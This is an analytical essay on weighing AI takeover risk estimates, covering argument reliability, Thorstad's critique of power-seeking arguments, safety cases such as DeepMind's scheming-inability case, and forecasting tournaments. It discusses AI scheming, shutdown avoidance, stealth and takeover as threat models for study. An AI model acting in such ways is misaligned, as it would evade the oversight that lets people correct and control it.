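Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a million to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is unsound adds 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Doubt about the argument could in principle lower the estimate, but only by one in a million at most.

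### How often scientific arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues started with retractions. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treated this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also looked at calculation errors. Hospital staff, who do simple arithmetic under pressure, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. They concluded that one error per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess for risk assessments.

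These rates are only a rough guide to collider safety, because the papers were mostly medical and many of the errors, such as rounding mistakes, were too trivial to make a paper's conclusion false.

A more careful estimate splits A into three parts: the background *theory* and the *model* that applies it to the case must both be adequate, and the *calculation* must be correct. P(A) is then P(theory) × P(model|theory) × P(calculation). Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed on theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. They expected four to eight megatons and got 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software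 used imperial units and another used metric.

A study of an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the published risk. The machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. If strange matter did sometimes destroy planets, nobody on those planets would survive to notice, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion survived even though the argument was unsound, which is a reason to keep the fallback low when physicists make the argument.

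Several independent arguments give more assurance than one longer argument. Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes a collider produced would evaporate. If some didn't, they argued, those would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. Any that did lose their charge would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a thousand.

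Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC needed more study. The Earth then held about 6.5 billion people, so keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires a total risk of disaster below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it is unsound must be below 0.15%, and they saw no evidence for so low a number. They applied the same reasoning to their own argument. In their example, it raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who is 90% sure that this revision is a mistake should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million.

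### When the argument is for danger

Allowing for the chance that Carlsmith's or Soares's argument is wrong usually lowers the estimated risk from AI, because both argue that disaster is a serious possibility. The same allowance raised the estimated risk from colliders, where physicists had argued that disaster was nearly impossible. Ord and colleagues considered the correction unimportant for moderate risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%, but it is that small only if we trust the argument almost completely. Few people have that much trust in a forecast about machines that don't exist yet.

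Suppose two people agree that the risk of AI takeover is 35% if a particular model of it is sound and 0.1% if it is not. One thinks the model is 90% likely to be sound and gets a total risk of 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or 31.5%. The other thinks it is 1% likely to be sound and gets 0.01 × 35% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or 0.45%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 70, and the crux is how much they trust the model.

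If two people differ only in how much they trust the argument itself, comparing their steps would not reveal this. If both fill in a six-step table on the assumption that the reasoning is sound, their tables will be identical. More likely, the doubter will lower the probability of every step to reflect the distrust. Six steps at 84% multiply to 35%, and six steps at 41% multiply to about 0.45%. A log decomposition would then assign a sixth of the gap to each step, and the two could spend months arguing about all six without discussing whether the argument is sound.

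A better way is to write the argument down and ask each person three questions. What is the risk if this argument is sound? How likely is it to be sound? What would you say the risk was if you learned that it wasn't? Then swap one answer at a time and recalculate. Here are two imaginary forecasters, Ada and Ben, who differ on both trust and fallback:

| | Risk if sound | Trust | Fallback | Total |
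|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 35% | 90% | 5% | 32.0% |
| Ben | 35% | 10% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Ben with Ada's trust | 35% | 90% | 0.1% | 31.5% |
| Ben with Ada's fallback | 35% | 10% | 5% | 8.0% |

If Ben adopted Ada's trust in the argument, nearly the whole gap between their estimates would close, while adopting Ada's fallback would close about a sixth of it. Trust also matters more for Ada's estimate, which would fall to 8.0% with Ben's trust but only to 31.5% with Ben's fallback. If both had put only 1% trust in the argument, the fallback would have been the crux, with totals of 5.3% for Ada and 0.45% for Ben.

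Trust is an awkward crux because no single event settles it. Ord and colleagues suggest testing it by seeing whether the same theory also predicts smaller, more common accidents, and whether those happen at the expected rate. Ada and Ben could agree in advance on what the theory of AI takeover predicts about today's systems and how much each result should change their trust.

### Thorstad's reasons for distrust

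David Thorstad, the philosopher with the lowest total for Carlsmith's premises, has since given detailed reasons to doubt this kind of argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with many different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. But money is useful for most of Thorstad's own goals, and Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. For a catastrophe, AI systems would have to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls the claim that they would do this *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, and argues that neither the leading informal argument nor the leading mathematical one establishes it.

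The informal argument is that training will give AI systems the wrong goals. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. Documented cases are milder. One program that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these cases involve very simple programs, that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs, and that language models have a much better grasp of what people want. When Thorstad put the cancer example to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused to infect anyone and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that can recognise what people would object to might still not act on that knowledge.

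The mathematical argument comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room with a few options, or enter a room with more. They considered all the ways of shuffling the agent's rewards among the possible outcomes. Most of the shuffles favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad has three objections:

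- The theorem may help explain why a system bent on taking power would be hard to switch off, but it doesn't explain why a system would be bent on taking power.
- Suppose we replace shutdown with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever. Most shuffles now favour going there. Either this easy fix removes the danger, or counting options is a bad way to predict behaviour.
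- A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her does not become more dangerous because it is also possible to blackmail or murder her. Upbringing shapes people's values, and training shapes an AI system's, so neither is a random draw from all the possibilities.

The last objection seems right about the theorem. It shifts the dispute to how reliably training produces the values developers want, which researchers can study with experiments.

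Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made a similar complaint about another leading argument, that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks the argument rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support. A Forecasting Research Institute study found that many skeptical forecasters share this distrust of long theoretical arguments. Few of these arguments have made predictions that time could have refuted, so the poor record the forecasters have in mind consists mostly of arguments with gaps in them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the usual argument but notes that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable".

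Even if Thorstad is right, this only shows that P(A) is low, and the total still depends on the fallback. The formula is also a problem for Thorstad's earlier total of 0.00002%. Carlsmith's original argument gives 5%, so anyone who sees even a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is sound, numbers included, must put the total at 0.005% or more, 250 times Thorstad's figure. A very low estimate of AI risk requires the same near-certainty that Ord and colleagues found missing in the LHC case.

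Thorstad also argues that the unprecedented policy interest in AI risk requires a correspondingly strong argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends nearly the opposite standard: a warning of a large enough disaster deserves attention even if the evidence is rough. It compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. It also argues that contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Two people could agree on every number in the formula and still disagree about which standard a government should use.

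### Where the fallback comes from

A skeptic who sets the theory aside still needs a number for P(X|not A), and that number also depends on an argument. Usually the skeptic picks a *reference class*, a group of past cases that seem similar, and counts how often they ended in disaster. One such class is new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. If something has never happened in n trials, a common rule of thumb puts its chance on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). That gives about 1% if the skeptic counts 100 major technologies, and 0.01% if the skeptic counts 10,000 inventions. Someone who instead compares AI with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones will get a much higher number. The class of past technologies also has the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the cosmic-ray argument, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count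 it.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, shows that the unit of risk also matters. Some reference classes, like asteroid strikes, give a risk per year, while others, like the invention of a new kind of machine, give a risk per event. Freitas Groff therefore kept separate estimates for ten years, 50 years and a single event.

Ord and colleagues call P(X|not A) the hardest term to estimate. One reason is that an argument can be unsound in many ways, with very different consequences. A forecaster might think that if the case for AI takeover fails, there is a 60% chance that AI progress stalls and the risk is zero, a 30% chance that AI turns out to be easy to control and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the danger is real but comes by a route nobody described, with a risk of 10%. P(X|not A) is then 1.03%, nearly all of it from the unforeseen route. Asking for this breakdown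 shows what a forecaster who only answers "0.1%" has left out. It also shows whether the forecaster counts AI-assisted terrorism as part of X, because that risk remains even if every claim about power-seeking machines is false.

Lohn's rule for dividing up ignorance has the same difficulty, because it in effect sets the fallback equal to P(X|A). If one person takes a low fallback from history and another takes a high one from Lohn's rule, they will disagree even if they trust the argument equally. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* considers it almost impossible to merge a detailed argument with a reference class "in any deep way". The formula merges them only by taking a weighted average. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects such estimates as a basis for policy, but a government that ignores them still has to decide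 how seriously to take the risk.

### Counting the same doubt twice

People can also count the same doubt twice in the formula. Suppose a forecaster thinks the theory of power-seeking has an even chance of being right, and that alignment is 80% likely to be difficult if the theory is right and certain to be easy if it is wrong. The forecaster gives the alignment step 40%, and the other steps multiply to 50%, so the total is 20%. If the forecaster then sets P(A), their trust in the argument, at 50% because of the same doubt about the theory, that doubt halves the risk a second time and the first term of the formula falls to 10%. The doubt should be counted either in the alignment step or in P(A), but not in both.

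We can check for this by asking what probability the forecaster would give each step if they were certain that the underlying theory was right. If the probability of a step rises, the original estimate already included doubt about the theory. Carlsmith's worry that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong isn't about any particular step, so it can go into P(A) without being counted twice.

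Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the distinction with a weather forecaster. Suppose the forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions have been right 95% of the time. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is, which is separate from the forecast itself, even when the forecast is a probability such as a 70% chance of sun.

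### Stating confidence in AI safety cases

That analogy comes from work on *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They are the AI industry's counterpart to the collider reports, and readers need to know how far to trust both. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a case a *defeater*.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a small part of one case, the claim that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in this claim, which had seven components, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The team doubted that anyone could reach that level, especially for claims about the future. The method also treats the components as independent,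 even though several might depend on the same staff and budget, and it gives a case a lower score when more of its reasoning is explicit. Soares's list of conditions for survival had the same effect.

Practitioners often name effort as a barrier to using such methods. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated that putting numbers on a case with about 350 parts takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. They based the size on six published cases, including one from the LHC. But they assumed that each decision takes 30 seconds for a step in the argument and five minutes for a piece of evidence. Five minutes seems short for deciding whether a test can reveal a hidden ability.

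Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues ran into that problem when they examined a real case (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that it had failed tests of these abilities. DeepMind gave no estimate of its confidence and left several defeaters unresolved.

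Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and objected most strongly to its theory. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes, both without any stealth. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities as tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They used these words instead of likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. Without a figure for P(A), a reader can't calculate a total risk, but the review does show which part of the argument to doubt most.

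A safety case can also stop being trustworthy as AI improves. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect that arguments from inability, which hold that a system is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm, will soon stop working for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent displayed in a 2026 security incident.

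They also applied their method to an argument for danger, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divided its main argument into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, its goals will not protect human survival, it will overpower human control, and the first fatal failure will be final. Much of the evidence is theory and analogy, because the systems do not exist yet. They accepted some of the book's simplifications as true enough to be useful, but doubted that AI abilities will keep growing with computing power and data until they reach superintelligence. They suspected that nobody could dismiss all the serious defeaters, so they did not expect anyone to produce a final assessment of confidence in the argument. They also noted that the argument leaves out catastrophes from less capable AI, such as those caused by human malice or the erosion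 of institutions, which belong in the fallback of anyone who rejects the book's conclusion.

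## The 2022 tournament and the Olympiad forecasts that came due

Ord and colleagues suggested testing a theory of disaster by checking what it predicts about smaller, more common events. Since we can't yet score people's forecasts about 2100, we can test them in a similar way by scoring what they predicted for 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute had this in mind when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and the 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on their final forecasts.

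The institute wanted participants to persuade one another as well as to be right. Some questions were too distant to score, so it tried another kind of reward, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes. It paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted accurately what other participants would forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have brought the two groups to a shared estimate, but they finished nowhere near one. These are their median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

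| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts' figure for extinction caused by AI, 3%, is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so moving someone from the lower figure to the higher would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about eight. In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI, but those are the table's figures for extinction from any cause.

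### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their forecasts much, even among the most active. The tournament's format may be one reason. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants complained that it made real argument difficult. One recalled waiting over a week for feedback, having forgotten most of the question by then, and feeling no connection to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

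The experts were also an unusual group. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% may therefore be weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it puzzling that careful Bayesians could argue for four months without persuading one another. They offer a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people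 were. The overestimate does look like bias, but the difference between near and distant forecasts need not be. Someone who thinks that today's systems are fairly harmless and much more capable ones will be deadly should give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

The participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Similarly, the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave nearly the same chance of a trillion-dollar AI failure as he did, but disagreed with him about what would happen next. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is, which forecasts of AI progress would not measure.

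Small probabilities are also hard to measure. In a survey of the public for the same project, asking for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already thought through their views. Even a much weaker effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

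### A gold medal in 2025

One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Contestants at the Olympiad attempt six problems worth seven points each, three in each of two sessions of four and a half hours.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had a system that solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The result came three years after the 2022 tournament, in which the superforecasters had expected it to take 13 years and the experts eight.

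Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces other forecasters' median dates for the same event, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 in July 2022 and 2026 in July 2024. At the time of the tournament, its experts were therefore close to the prevailing forecast, and the superforecasters expected the event about six years later than that forecast.

Greg Burnham had advised people to look beyond the medal, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little about AI progress. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. That is a good reason not to have changed one's mind much in July 2025, but it doesn't help the 2022 forecasters, because it means AI had reached roughly this level even earlier.

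### How the near-term forecasts scored

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. These results were on the Olympiad and three standard tests for language models: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

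| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The ratios are likelihood ratios in the experts' favour. The four results are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better, but the true combined ratio is probably much lower, and perhaps not much higher than the largest single ratio.

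Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

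Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

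The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so a regulator couldn't use the accuracy scores to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

These results don't rule out a link. With 38 questions, much of the difference between two people's scores is luck, which makes a real correlation hard to see. The scores also mix AI with topics like hydrogen prices. One commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus, which had both done well in another contest, gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and the choice of names might be biased.

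### A bet worth one bit

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky also tried to test their views on near-term events. In late 2021 they had argued about whether AI would transform the world gradually, as Christiano expected, or through a sudden jump in ability, as Yudkowsky expected. They had great trouble finding a bet that would separate these views.

Yudkowsky named several things that seemed more likely in Christiano's version of the future: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years or less before the world ends, and a company spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect the salaries or the training run either. He was happy to bet on rapid growth, but they struggled to find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the world ended. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered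 very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clean example that would be settled in time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet about the Olympiad, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. Christiano initially thought an AI gold was well over five years away, but he raised his estimate after looking at old problems and the scores needed for gold. He put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

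Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the medal has a likelihood ratio of two in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of "epistemic credit", since a bit is a doubling of the odds. An onlooker who trusted the two equally beforehand would now be 67% confident that Yudkowsky had the better model. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the onlooker would have been only 52% confident that Christiano had the better model.

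Even one bit may be too large an update, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable for onlookers not to update much, and one commenter proposed a ratio of 1.05. Christiano described the bet mostly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The result would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in areas with heavy investment, because theorem proving had attracted little.

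In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but not if the company had made a hundred attempts and reported the best one. He also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would win gold in a year with convenient problems. The winning systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, but the bet's terms gave no extra credit for that over a specialised program.

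After the contest, Christiano confirmed that the bet's condition had been met, and the market paid out. Yudkowsky had written on the market's page that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled from their own viewpoints, and that he hoped they would write it up. Christiano's other prediction held, because neither system solved problem six. Mowshowitz notes that this makes the outcome less clear-cut, since Christiano's doubts had largely been about the hardest problem. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that problem, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

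### When a missed date changes a risk estimate

A forecaster can be badly wrong about when an AI will win an Olympiad medal and still have little reason to change a risk estimate for 2100. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.5% chance of causing extinction if it does. The total risk is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the Olympiad result made this person certain that powerful AI would arrive, and decades earlier than they had thought, the total would rise only to 0.5%. To reach the experts' 3%, they would also have to raise their estimate of the chance that powerful AI causes extinction once it arrives, and a maths contest provides little evidence about that.

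Arrival dates matter much more for a nearer deadline, such as 2030. They also matter to someone who thinks speed itself is dangerous. The later expert panel put the risk at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. On those figures, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% raises the overall risk from 3.6% to 5.2%.

Christiano had written in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI abilities, from 30% to about 50%. A hard takeoff would leave people less time to correct mistakes, so the second update could well raise a risk estimate too, although he didn't say by how much.

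A missed forecast might also lower our trust in the forecaster. People had argued this way against a high estimate before the Olympiad result gave them a reason to do so against low ones. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk more than anyone and developed many of the early arguments. But it contends that he also made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, and that these at least cancel out the reasons to defer to him. The superforecasters are more vulnerable to this criticism because their record is the main reason to listen to them.

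Suppose a regulator gives the tournament's two groups equal weight, and so puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1.7%, the average of the experts' 3% and the other group's 0.38%. If the regulator then treats the Olympiad as evidence about which group to believe, the likelihood ratio of 3.7 raises the experts' weight to 79% and the estimate to 2.4%. Even if the regulator counts all four AI results as independent, the estimate reaches only 3.0%.

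That calculation assumes that whatever made the experts better at predicting test scores also makes them better at predicting extinction. They may have followed language-model research more closely, which wouldn't help them judge whether governments could contain a dangerous system. The superforecasters' mistakes also don't suggest that they generally expect too little change, since they expected too much from green technology. A poor record can also go out of date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year's AI tests were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

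The wrong medal forecast matters most if the belief behind it also produced the forecaster's risk estimate. Someone who gives 0.38% because they expect AI progress to stall has lost part of their reason for that figure, while someone who gives it because they expect people to keep control of even very capable systems has lost much less. One way to tell them apart is to ask, before a result is known, how that result would change their risk estimate. The institute did this in a follow-up study in 2023.

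## Eight weeks of organised argument between skeptics and concerned forecasters

The follow-up was an *adversarial collaboration*, an inquiry that opponents design together. Scientists who disagree more often publish rival studies, with each side choosing its own methods. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took part in several adversarial collaborations and argued in 2003 that they would bring science closer to its ideal of cumulative, shared work.

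The choice of method can matter a great deal. Psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, the two are equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), Bowes, Clark and colleagues formed a team that included supporters of all three views. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and dropped every one that any of them considered flawed. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see new evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. People with extreme views were also slightly more rigid. The team concluded that effects this small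 don't support broad claims about politics and rigidity. However, they had deliberately not set in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, which left each side some room to interpret the result.

New data can bring opponents closer to agreement. In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, reported on a dispute about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. People tend to overestimate it, and the two camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models organised the camps' claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined. The overestimate was larger for faces from local minorities, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged once they saw the results.

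Adversarial collaborations don't usually produce such convergence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. All 29 came from finished or nearly finished projects, so the survey probably overstates how well the method works.

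The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had a harder task, because no experiment can show in advance whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. They could only exchange arguments and existing evidence, and try to identify events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds.

### How the study worked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a study that ran through April and May 2023 with two groups of 11 people. The *skeptics* were nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The *concerned* participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%, but three gave 10% or less. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid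 for the study, recommended the first concerned participants, and the organisers then searched more widely.

Before the debate, the organisers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Both groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

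The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far AI experts and forecasters disagree in general. The skeptics had been through four months of argument in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to give a higher estimate would not have qualified as a skeptic, so the skeptics were unusually hard to convince.

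Staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, helped choose both the advocates for concern and the skeptics' reading, and other advocates might have made a different case. If their involvement biased the study, it probably gave the concerned side a better chance to persuade the skeptics, because the concerned participants had no comparable course of reading and expert sessions.

The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if over 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This covers a war or an engineered disease in which AI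 played an essential part. But the definition of catastrophe excludes a future in which AI permanently takes power and several million people live on in a working economy. Carlsmith's definition could include that future, so his figures and this study's are estimates of different events.

### How far the forecasts moved

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% in base-10 log odds, from 2.52 to 2.32. The two groups' final estimates did not overlap, with every skeptic at 2% or lower and every concerned participant at 2.4% or higher.

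In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so one person can move it, and one person accounted for the small shift in each group. The concerned participant in the middle went from 25% to 20% because the reaction to AI risk in recent months had been more serious than expected. If that person had stayed at 25%, the group's median would have stayed there too, even though five others lowered their forecasts. The skeptic in the middle went from 0.10% to 0.12%, citing uncertainty about where AI development was heading and a growing suspicion that people would come to depend on AI too much to restrict it.

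Participants' individual reasons are more informative than the medians. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six pointed to the political response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react. One of them made the group's largest change, from 60% to 30%, partly because of this response. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, had left regulation out of the original estimate and then thought about it more carefully, so the project may have contributed to that change.

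One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after the discussions made it seem more likely that AI would take over without immediately wiping people out. This participant changed their mind about what happens after a takeover, so their estimate might not have changed under Carlsmith's definition.

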